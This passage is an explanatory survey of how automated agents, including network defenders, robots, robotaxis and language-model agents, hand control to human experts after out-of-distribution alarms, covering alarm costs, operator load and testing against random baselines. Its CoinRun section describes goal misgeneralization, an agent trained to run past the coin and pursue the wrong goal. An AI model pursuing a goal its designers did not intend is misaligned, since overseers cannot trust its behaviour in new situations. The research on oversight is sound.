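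For the test with an unknown attacker, Samaddar and colleagues removed the B_line policy, the B_line PNN and the branch that chooses between policies. They then ran up to 1,000 episodes with the same switch. The monitor again detected the switch promptly, but they describe the number of out-of-distribution transitions per episode as significantly higher. The remaining policy and PNN both came from episodes against Meander, so this increase is expected.

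Although Samaddar and colleagues want to pass such situations to experts, no human takes part in their experiments. The system restores machines automatically and has no step that alerts a person if the alarms continue.

Their results do suggest when to add such a call. When a suitable policy was available, the automatic response ended the alarms after at most two unfamiliar transitions. A third alarm within a few steps would therefore suggest that the response had failed, so it is a stronger reason to interrupt someone than the first alarm. But if a mistake could do serious harm, the system should call a human at the first alarm and use the automatic response while it waits.

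### The price of a restore

The defender loses a point for every Restore, even after a false alarm, because restoring a machine interrupts service. Potteiger and colleagues report that the defender KEEP lost an average of 16.8 points per episode against Meander, so one needless Restore would add about 6% to that loss. If a monitor raised false alarms on 5% of steps and restored a machine each time, the defender would lose about 5 extra points per 100 steps. With the count table and a threshold of zero, it would lose an average of only a few hundredths of a point per episode, because the table raised false alarms in 1.5% of Meander episodes.

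The benefit of a Restore depends on which machine is compromised. The defender loses a point per step while a server is compromised, so a Restore more than offsets its own penalty if it removes the attacker more than one step earlier than the agent would have. A compromised user host loses the defender only 0.1 points per step, so the same Restore takes ten steps to offset its penalty. Restoring also takes up the defender's turn, which it could have used for something more urgent.

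On a real network, the harm from a Restore would vary much more. Restoring the operational server might halt the factory, which is what the attacker wanted. A Restore could also erase traces that an analyst needs to identify a new attack, so the system should save a copy of the machine first.

### How long a human needs

Research on partly automated cars has measured how quickly people can take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the start of manual driving. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that drivers take about 2.72 seconds on average to react, but in its road tests, two cars asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane.

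A driver can react quickly without understanding the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarizes several studies of how much notice drivers need. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another, they were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30 seconds' notice.

These drivers were already sitting in the car, whereas a network analyst may be working on something else and has to reconstruct recent events on 13 machines before choosing among 145 actions. This could easily take ten minutes. The attacker needs only three steps to take control of a machine it can reach, so if a step lasts one minute, it could take over three more machines before the analyst acts. The fallback therefore has to contain the attack at least until the analyst can act.

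### Lost skill and ignored alarms

People also get worse at tasks they rarely perform. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them with the tasks that designers could not automate. Operators then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

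A good monitor makes this worse, because days may pass between false alarms, and real hand-overs might be even rarer. Regular simulator exercises would keep analysts in practice and provide the human failure rates needed for the hand-over cost rule.

A monitor that raises many false alarms creates a different problem, alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. This is a particular concern for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks. If only 1.9% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 98% of the time.

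The share of attacks that people respond to is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of real alarms that the analyst investigates properly. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of attacks but raises so many false alarms that the worn-down analyst investigates only half of the real ones. Together they catch 47.5% of attacks. A monitor with fewer false alarms that detects 60% of attacks would do better, at 54%, if the analyst investigated 90% of its real alarms.

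Data on language-model agents suggest how people respond to frequent requests for approval. CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, quotes Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% as they gain experience. Fatigue could be one reason, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so many may have switched from checking every action to watching for trouble.

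The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and humans interrupted in 7.1%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the software company Cosmic. One question about every six turns is manageable with a single agent, but someone supervising ten would get about 16 questions for every ten turns each agent took. The figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. A request for clarification may only mean that the user's instructions were vague, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may not realise that it should ask.

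### Operator load

A designer can estimate the staff needed from the number of alarms and the time each one takes:

load = alarms per hour × minutes per alarm / 60.

A load of 1 keeps one person constantly busy. Suppose a company protects 20 networks, each taking one step a minute, and an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm. Together, the networks take 1,200 steps an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step produces 12 false alarms an hour and a load of 2, which would keep two analysts constantly busy. At a rate of 0.015%, the load is 0.03.

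Analysts also need spare time, because alarms arrive irregularly. A standard queueing formula for one analyst, which assumes that alarms arrive at random and that handling times vary widely, is

average wait = minutes per alarm × load / (1 − load).

| Alarms per hour | Load | Average wait before the analyst starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 minutes |
| 4.8 | 0.8 | 40 minutes |
| 5.4 | 0.9 | 90 minutes |
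| 6 | 1 | Grows without limit |

Going from 4.8 to 5.4 alarms an hour adds only an eighth to the work but more than doubles the wait.

The formula is far too optimistic when many alarms have the same cause, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

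By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If 1,500 cars had asked for help at the same moment and each request had taken a minute, the last car would have waited about 20 minutes. The connection to the remote staff typically adds 150 to 250 milliseconds each way, a negligible delay by comparison.

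The backlog also delayed people who needed to reach the company. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. From July 2026, a California law requires companies like Waymo to connect these callers to a human within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the blackout an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. A monitoring system could apply a similar rule by switching every site to its fallback when the queue becomes too long. But this works only if the fallback is safe when all sites use it at once. Pulling over, for example, would not work for 1,500 cars on the same street.

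Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark intersections don't need to send separate requests, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports. A network monitor could similarly group alarms that involve the same unseen transition and let one analyst respond to all of them, but a single wrong answer would then affect every site.

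Even a grouped response may have to handle sites in a particular order. During the blackout some taxis blocked others, so staff might have had to move certain cars first. Stanford CIS points out that choosing an order is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate the normal workload. Waymo did say that its cars resolve most requests before a human responds, according to Particle News. This saves staff time, but it also suggests that many cars request help sooner than they need to.

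### When the human's reliability changes

A person's reliability can change within a single shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they identified as healthy, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues train a router that takes such changes into account when it chooses between a classifier and a human expert. The best rule is to defer to the expert when

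P_t(expert is right | x) ≥ max over y of P(y | x),

where x is the case, y is a possible answer and t is the case's position in the expert's sequence of work. The right-hand side is the probability that the best possible classifier's answer is correct.

The router has two versions. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and also receives the expert's most recent known result. The router receives feedback on whether the expert was right only for cases that it deferred and someone later checked.

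In one experiment, Mou and colleagues simulated three experts labelling small photographs, each following a real annotator's changing accuracy over 50 steps. A router that ignored time achieved 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% accuracy with the three experts, while the recurrent version achieved 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

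Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's usual pattern of good and bad periods. Without feedback on the expert's results, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, adding 0.58 points in one such test. A security team could therefore start with something simple, such as a record of how analysts perform at different hours of a shift.

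The method doesn't transfer directly to OOD alarms, however. When a radiologist gets tired, the router can give more cases to the classifier because the classifier still performs as well as before. After an OOD alarm, the agent's ability is in doubt, so even a tired analyst may be the better choice. Calling a colleague who has just started a shift, or keeping the fallback running for longer, would usually be safer.

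A router that rarely defers to an expert cannot detect that the expert's performance has recovered. Mou and colleagues therefore suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback, which a security team could do with simulated attacks. They also warn that employers could use these performance records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions.

### What to put in the alarm message

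A hand-over can replace a correct decision with a wrong one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas, based on preliminary findings. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car, which could have rejected this advice, drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

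The investigators have not yet established why the worker gave the wrong answer. Still, a system could ask a second person to confirm any answer that conflicts with its own evidence, as long as waiting is safe. The car had already stopped for the bus, so waiting a few more seconds would probably have done no harm.

In the example network, a message that contained only an anomaly score would leave the analyst to reconstruct everything else. A more useful message might read:

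> At 14:32, an exploit was detected on enterprise server 2 at plant 7, right after a scan of user host 3. The training data includes 200 visits to this situation, none with this outcome. Server 2 was restored at 14:33, and a disk copy was saved. The proposed next action is to restore server 1 at 14:43 unless blocked. Two other plants have had the same alarm since 14:20.

The analyst needs the number of visits to judge how strong the evidence is, and must know about the Restore because it changed the server after the alarm. The other two plants suggest a common cause, such as a new attack or a faulty software update. The deadline makes clear what will happen if nobody answers. The designer should choose that default carefully, because many messages may not get an answer in time during a surge.

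### Returning control to the agent

Some systems never give up control, so nobody has to hand it back. Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers who answer questions while the car continues to drive itself. Tesla, by contrast, told Senator Markey's office that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Advice works well for a single unclear decision, such as whether to cross a dark intersection. If the whole situation is unfamiliar, the agent may need advice again at the next step, and a full takeover could save the human time.

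In a full takeover, control should pass to the human only when they accept it, because otherwise there may be a period when nobody is in charge. Deciding when to return control is harder. Waiting for the alarms to stop is unreliable, because an analyst, like a retrained policy, will take actions that are missing from the count table, and these will cause alarms even after the attack is over.

A better check is to look up the current state together with the action the agent would take there. If the pair appears rarely or never in the log, the situation is still unfamiliar. If the pair is common, the agent can resume acting while the analyst watches and can still block its commands.

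The analyst should keep watching until a fixed number of consecutive steps have passed without an alarm. Suppose each step in a changed environment has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the other steps. There would then be a 12% chance of seeing no alarm in 20 steps even though the problem remained, and it would take 44 steps to reduce this chance below 1%. If the analyst left too early, control might pass back and forth, and the analyst would need several minutes to catch up each time.

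If a new kind of attack caused the alarm, the old policy will probably fail against it again, so the agent needs retraining before it takes over. Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against an attacker that used the stealthy exploit. KEEP's average score against this attacker rose from −757.5 to −55.2, and the share of steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server fell from 71% to 8%. KEEP became slightly worse against the familiar attackers. Its score against B_line, for example, fell from −14.9 to −24.9.

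The retrained policy also needs a new monitor. Collecting the data for it takes about 27 hours per attacker, on top of the time needed to identify the attack and retrain the defender. The analysts and the fallback would have to protect the network for more than a day, so the company needs enough staff to respond to the first alarm and then cover several shifts.

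## Testing whether hand-overs improve results

A monitor that is good at detecting unfamiliar steps may still raise alarms after the agent has failed, or in situations the agent would have handled well. A tester therefore has to let someone respond to the alarms and measure how well the agent and its helper do the task together.

### The random baseline

Suppose an agent completes 60% of its episodes alone, and an expert would complete 90%. When a monitor hands control to the expert on 30% of steps, they complete 75% together. A good expert who acts on 30% of steps will usually improve the result, whichever steps they are, so the 15-point gain isn't enough to show that the monitor's timing is good. If they complete 78% when the expert takes over on a random 30% of steps, the monitor's timing is worse than chance.

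The tester should run the system at many monitor thresholds and plot task performance against the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. A second curve shows performance when the agent asks at random, with a fixed probability at every step. The monitor's choice of when to ask improves on random timing only where its curve is above the second one.

Asking for help at random steps can be a strong baseline because it spreads requests over the whole episode. If the dangerous part of an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent asks with 10% probability at each step, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of asking at least once during that part. A monitor that makes the same number of requests, but only after the danger has passed, cannot prevent the failure.

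### The agent that ran past the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, ran this comparison on the platform game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent could succeed by running right and ignoring the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running to the wall. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

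A second agent, trained on the test levels, stood in for the human expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one step. Trinh and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 levels, and the agent scored 10 on a level if it reached the coin and 0 otherwise. They did not deduct points for asking for help, since the right penalty depends on the application. Instead, they compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

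Five of the methods used the agent's action probabilities, or the raw scores from which the network computes them. For example, the agent asked for help if its most probable action had a low probability, or if the entropy of the action probabilities was high. All five methods did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, but worse than asking at random. The differences between the five were not significant.

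The thresholds were percentiles of the agent's confidence on the training levels. At the 20th percentile, the agent asks when its confidence is lower than it was on 80% of training steps. With this threshold, it asked on very nearly 20% of steps in the test levels, and the rates for the other percentiles matched just as closely. The agent was apparently about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training, so its confidence could hardly have been used to tell the two kinds of level apart.

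Trinh and colleagues also found that the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. In training, the level ended at the wall, so standing there with nothing happening was new to the agent.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to place normal observations close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score. One version received the screen image and did only slightly better than the action probabilities. The other received the output of the policy network's second-to-last layer and did clearly better, but only about as well as asking at random. Its requests came throughout the level, and they found no connection between the requests and the coin. Its requests may have been effectively random, which would explain the similar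 result.

### Features the agent never learned

Asking at random would be hard to beat if good timing could improve results only slightly. To get an idea of how much good timing could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels, with the expert available. At every step, each policy chose between the first agent's action and the expert's. These policies have no practical use beyond this comparison, because a designer who could train on the new situation wouldn't need the monitor.

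Both methods did far better than every other method. They also beat the expert acting alone, so the expert was not perfect, and more help from the expert does not always improve results.

The policy that received the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the first agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second policy had learned to ask near ledges, because many of the coins in the test levels were on ledges.

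Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The coin's position never affected which action was best during training, so representing it would not have improved the agent's results. If so, no detector built on those features can detect that the coin has moved, however good its statistical method is. The same would apply to the detector that fits Gaussians to a policy's last hidden layer.

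The evidence for this is indirect, because a policy that doesn't use the coin may have found an easier strategy first. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to tell from the features whether the coin is present, but Trinh and colleagues do not report one. Still, the advice to give a monitor the raw observations as well as the agent's features is sound. The count table for the example network already uses the raw observations, because it matches all 52 bits, including any that the defender's policy ignores.

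### Nineteen environments

CoinRun is only one game, and the change made to it is particularly hard for this kind of monitor to handle. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a much broader test called YRC-Bench (short for "yield or request control"), revised in January 2026. It covers three simplified grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks.

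In each environment, a novice agent learns a set of training tasks alone. It is then given different tasks, which it does badly, but an expert is available. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts. The designer has to build this policy without access to the expert or the new tasks, just as the designer of a monitor has to prepare for situations nobody has encountered yet.

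Each step of help reduces the reward:

r_t(α) = R(s_t, a_t) − α × G / T if the expert acts, and R(s_t, a_t) otherwise.

Here G is the expert's average total reward on a test task, T is the average number of steps the expert takes, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for each step of help. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps and α is 0.5, each step of help subtracts 0.1 points. An expert who did the whole task would keep about half the reward. The benchmark repeats the test at several values of α and summarizes the results as the area under the curve of reward against α.

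This summary can favour very simple rules. If the penalties for asking are spread evenly from 0 to 1, always asking earns half of G on average, so never asking scores higher if the novice alone earns more than half as much as the expert.

A method also needs a threshold, but the designer has no expert to tune it with. Danesh and colleagues instead tune it on the training tasks, using a weakened copy of the novice as the novice and the fully trained novice as the expert. In the grid worlds and games, the weakened copy had half as much training. The designer keeps the threshold that works best for this pair.

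The rehearsal worked surprisingly well. When Danesh and colleagues instead chose the thresholds with the real expert on the real test tasks, most results hardly improved, though CoinRun was one of two clear exceptions. They had left out environments where no weakened copy did about as badly in training as the real novice did in the test, so the rehearsal may work less well elsewhere. A half-trained agent is also a poor model of the agent that ran past the coin, which was skilled and confident but had the wrong goal.

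### The results of YRC-Bench

Danesh and colleagues trained more than 2,600 policies, which took over 1,300 days of computing on a single graphics processor. They compared 23 methods, counting each choice of inputs separately:

| Type of method | Versions |
|---|---|
| Always ask, never ask, or toss a fair coin at each step | 3 |
| Ask at random, with a tuned probability | 1 |
| Ask when the novice's confidence is low | 5 |
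| Ask when Deep SVDD reports an anomaly | 7 |
| Oracle trained with the expert on the test tasks | 7 |

Apart from the oracle, no method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The tuned methods together came first in 14, so always asking, never asking or tossing a coin was apparently best in the other five.

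Replacing the ordinary methods with the oracle brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments, so the timing of hand-overs there could have been much better. The oracle usually did better with raw observations than with only the novice's features or action probabilities, which fits the explanation for the CoinRun result.

Methods based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, the out-of-distribution detector, in 10 of the 19 environments, mainly in games and robot tasks. Danesh and colleagues conclude that designers should reconsider the assumption that complex detectors are always preferable when safety matters.

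This result calls for caution, partly because Deep SVDD ran with a software library's default settings. Its candidate thresholds were also evenly spaced between the lowest and highest scores, whereas those for confidence were percentiles. If most scores are close together and a few are very high, evenly spaced thresholds can leave the agent asking almost always at one threshold and almost never at the next.

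The appendix also reverses the detector's rule, saying that the expert takes over when the anomaly score is below the threshold. The agent would then ask for help in the most familiar situations. The main text states the rule correctly, so this may only be a writing error, but anyone who relies on the comparison should check the code.

Deep SVDD scores one observation at a time. YRC-Bench did not test any monitor that compares a predicted next state with the actual one, so it provides no evidence about how well hand-overs would work with PEDM, the per-machine surprise score or the count table.

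### Results in discrete grid worlds

The three MiniGrid tasks are closest to the example network, because the agent receives symbols and chooses from a short list of actions. In DoorKey, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It trains on a five-by-five grid and is tested on an eight-by-eight one. In LavaGap, it must get past lava, and in DistShift, it must navigate a grid that is larger in the test.

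Simple methods did best here. In DoorKey, asking for help when the network's highest raw action score was low did as well as the oracle. In LavaGap, the methods that came closest to the oracle were a version of Deep SVDD that received the novice's features and action probabilities, and a measure of the gap between the two most probable actions. Danesh and colleagues think LavaGap is easier because the lava creates a sharp boundary between safe moves and uncertain ones. They did not single out DistShift as a success.

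A different kind of agent gave a similar result on the same eight-by-eight version of DoorKey. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) paired a small language model with a larger one. The small model chose the actions and passed a decision to the large one when its choice was too uncertain. The researchers set the uncertainty threshold to produce about five requests per episode and compared these requests with random ones at the same target rate.

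One small model completed 95.0% of the DoorKey episodes with GPT-5.2 as the helper and perplexity as the measure of uncertainty. It completed 93.0% with random requests and 85.5% with no help. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the same pair completed 80.8%, compared with 77.0% when requests were random.

These gaps are small. In DoorKey, two points are four episodes out of 200. The ALFWorld gap is about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of 400 episodes are treated as independent. More persuasively, Piatrashyn and colleagues report that requests based on uncertainty beat random ones for every combination of models and tasks. But the actual number of requests could differ somewhat from the target because they set the threshold on episodes without a helper.

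Many of the ALFWorld requests came late, when an episode was already going badly, like the requests at the far wall in CoinRun. Late help may still have been useful in ALFWorld because the larger model had enough steps left to correct the mistake. In network defence, late help could be useful while the attacker controls only a user host, but much less so once the operational server is down.

### Alarms that come in time

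Whether detection makes an agent safer depends on how early the alarm comes and what the system does next. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested both with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. They changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted it as an accident if the robot dropped the box to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

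A nearest-neighbour detector, a network with memory and PEDM all looked good by the usual measure, with average AUROCs of about 0.90. Haider and colleagues then set each threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores and checked whether the alarm would have come early enough.

To find out what counted as early enough, they replayed each accident from the same starting conditions and stopped the robot one step before it, then two, and so on, until the accident no longer happened. On average, the robot had to stop 10 to 20 steps ahead, depending on the change. Some accidents happened even when the robot stopped, most of them with a box that moved by itself.

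The published rates imply the following counts for PEDM:

| Change | Accidents | Preventable by stopping | PEDM alarm in time | Alarms in episodes without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Ball instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |
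| Total | 198 | 151 | 122 | 227 of 302 |

PEDM would have prevented 81% of the preventable accidents, but it also raised an alarm in 75% of the episodes that would have ended without an accident.

Haider and colleagues did not include a random baseline, but the counts allow a rough one. Suppose the system chose 75% of episodes at random and kept the robot still from the start in those. If stopping early works at least as well as stopping at the last moment, this would prevent about 75% of the preventable accidents and needlessly stop about 75% of the harmless episodes. PEDM's 81% is only slightly better. For the heavier box, PEDM caught 43% of preventable accidents and raised alarms in 56% of harmless episodes, which is worse than random stopping would do.

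The coin would be a very poor monitor overall, because it would also stop the robot in 75% of normal episodes. PEDM's threshold flags only about 1% of normal steps. PEDM therefore detected that the task had changed, but after the change its alarms hardly distinguished dangerous episodes from harmless ones.

Needless stops matter because the robot could often complete the task without help. With the box near the table's edge, it did so in at least 35 of the 46 harmless episodes in which PEDM raised an alarm. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, also criticises novelty detectors for raising alarms when the robot can cope, and scores its own monitor by whether the robot goes on to fail. Predicting failure is a better target for hand-overs, but it requires examples of failures, which a designer may not have for situations nobody has foreseen.

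### When the help itself fails

Even a correct and timely alarm can achieve nothing if the response is poor. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI supervisor called Astra watches a robot policy and steps in when the robot seems to be stuck or about to do something unsafe. With supervision, the robot failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone. In one of them, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn, which may have been a false alarm.

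The supervisor had stepped in during all 11 of these failures. This counts against it less than it may seem, because a supervisor can hardly change the outcome without stepping in. Earlier runs with another supervising model, Sol, are more informative. Of 35 failed attempts at part of a task, the system recovered only 11 after the supervisor stepped in. The weak points were the corrective grasp, the retry and the return of control to the robot, all of which a test that ended at the alarm would have missed.

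### Tests with people

Most of this evidence comes from programs helping other programs, but *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts on 20 people supervising a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules, and one with alerts from a learned policy. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it constantly.

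The fixed rules raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy was trained to account for how well the robot would do alone and how much a human would help, which is close to the cost rule for hand-overs. Neither system was designed to detect unfamiliarity itself.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
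|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to more exploration with fewer alerts, which is a stronger result than more exploration with the same number. Workload was also lower than in either of the other conditions. Jiang and colleagues also report a 47% increase in the area explored per alert, but this is weak evidence about timing, since halving the number of alerts would double the measure even if the robot explored no more area.

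The learned policy clearly beat fixed rules that wait until the robot is already stuck, but the study did not compare it with alerts at random times. Participants said the alerts reminded them to turn back to the robot while they were busy with the other task, and random alerts might have some of the same effect. A fourth session with about 11 randomly timed alerts per person could measure how much the learned policy's timing contributed.

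Simulated replays provide some evidence that the human's help itself was useful. Jiang and colleagues took 40 randomly chosen situations and continued each one twice, once with a simulated human's guidance and once without. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with guidance. They did not report the same comparison for situations where the learned policy raised an alert, which would have shown whether its alerts came when help was especially valuable.

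*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) studied a related problem with human participants, testing which of two operators a nursing robot should call after a failure. Matching the operator to the failure led to more successful recoveries than alternating between the two. But the robot had already failed in each case, so the study does not show when a robot should ask for help.

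*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) compared help on request with full remote control and full autonomy. It acknowledges that it did not examine in detail what happens when the system mistakes a success for a failure or misses a real failure. All participants tried the three set-ups in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the comparison. None of these studies tested an out-of-distribution monitor with people responding to its alarms.

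### What simulated experts leave out

The expert in CoinRun took over instantly, acted for a single step and handed control back. The experts in YRC-Bench answer every request and perform well on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues defend this as a way to study separately when to hand over control, and note that real experts vary, have biases and do not always cost the same. A network analyst would also need time to understand the situation, and might be wrong or busy with another alarm.

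These simplifications probably favour random asking. In a 500-step episode, an agent that asks for help on a random 10% of steps makes about 45 separate requests, most lasting only one step. A program can answer them all, but a human who needs several minutes to catch up could not. A monitor that uses the same 50 steps of help in one continuous stretch makes a single request. Comparing the two methods at equal shares of steps is therefore fair only when a program provides the help.

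For human helpers, the random baseline should therefore match the number and length of the hand-overs as well as the share of steps. The easiest way to do this is to use the alarm times from a different episode. The human then gets the same number of interruptions, with the same lengths and spacing, but at moments unrelated to what the agent is doing. If performance is the same as with the monitor's original alarm times, the monitor's timing didn't help.

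The tester can also make a simulated expert more realistic before any people take part. The tester can delay the expert's first action, keep the fallback running until then, make the expert choose wrongly at a realistic rate, and penalize each hand-over as well as each step. If the monitor's advantage disappears with a delay of ten steps, there is little point in recruiting analysts.

### A test for the example network

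Samaddar and colleagues tested their monitor together with a response to its detections, which most detector studies do not do, but they did not compare this with triggering the same response at random times. That comparison matters because restoring machines occasionally might help against any attacker, whether or not the monitor has detected anything.

A better test would run the same episodes against RedSwitch, the attacker that changes strategy partway through, with several versions of the defender:

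| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No monitor | How the defender does alone |
| Monitor and response | The benefit of the whole system |
| Same response, with alarm times from another episode | How much of the benefit comes from timing |
| Alarm as soon as RedSwitch changes strategy | What perfect detection would achieve |
| Policy trained on these episodes to decide when to respond | How much better the timing could be |

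The test compares the defender's scores, including the point it loses for every Restore. If immediate alarms are no better than borrowed ones, a more accurate detector won't help, and the designer should improve the response instead. If the trained policy does much better than immediate alarms, responding as soon as the environment changes is not always best.

The test also needs episodes in which the attacker never changes strategy, because the monitor will run mostly in familiar conditions. A test that included only episodes with a change would miss most of the harm from false alarms. The tester should report results for the two kinds of episode separately and weight them by how often changes are likely in practice.

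Sessions with people take much more time than simulated episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 75% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,100 independent episodes in each group. At ten minutes per episode, that is more than 180 hours of human time per group. It therefore makes sense to compare thresholds and detectors with a simulated expert first, and then test only the best candidate and its random baseline with people.

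Showing every participant the same situations reduces the number of sessions needed. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used a recorded robot run, so each participant saw the same events until they stepped in. A security team could do this with recorded attacks and let the simulator continue from the analyst's first command.
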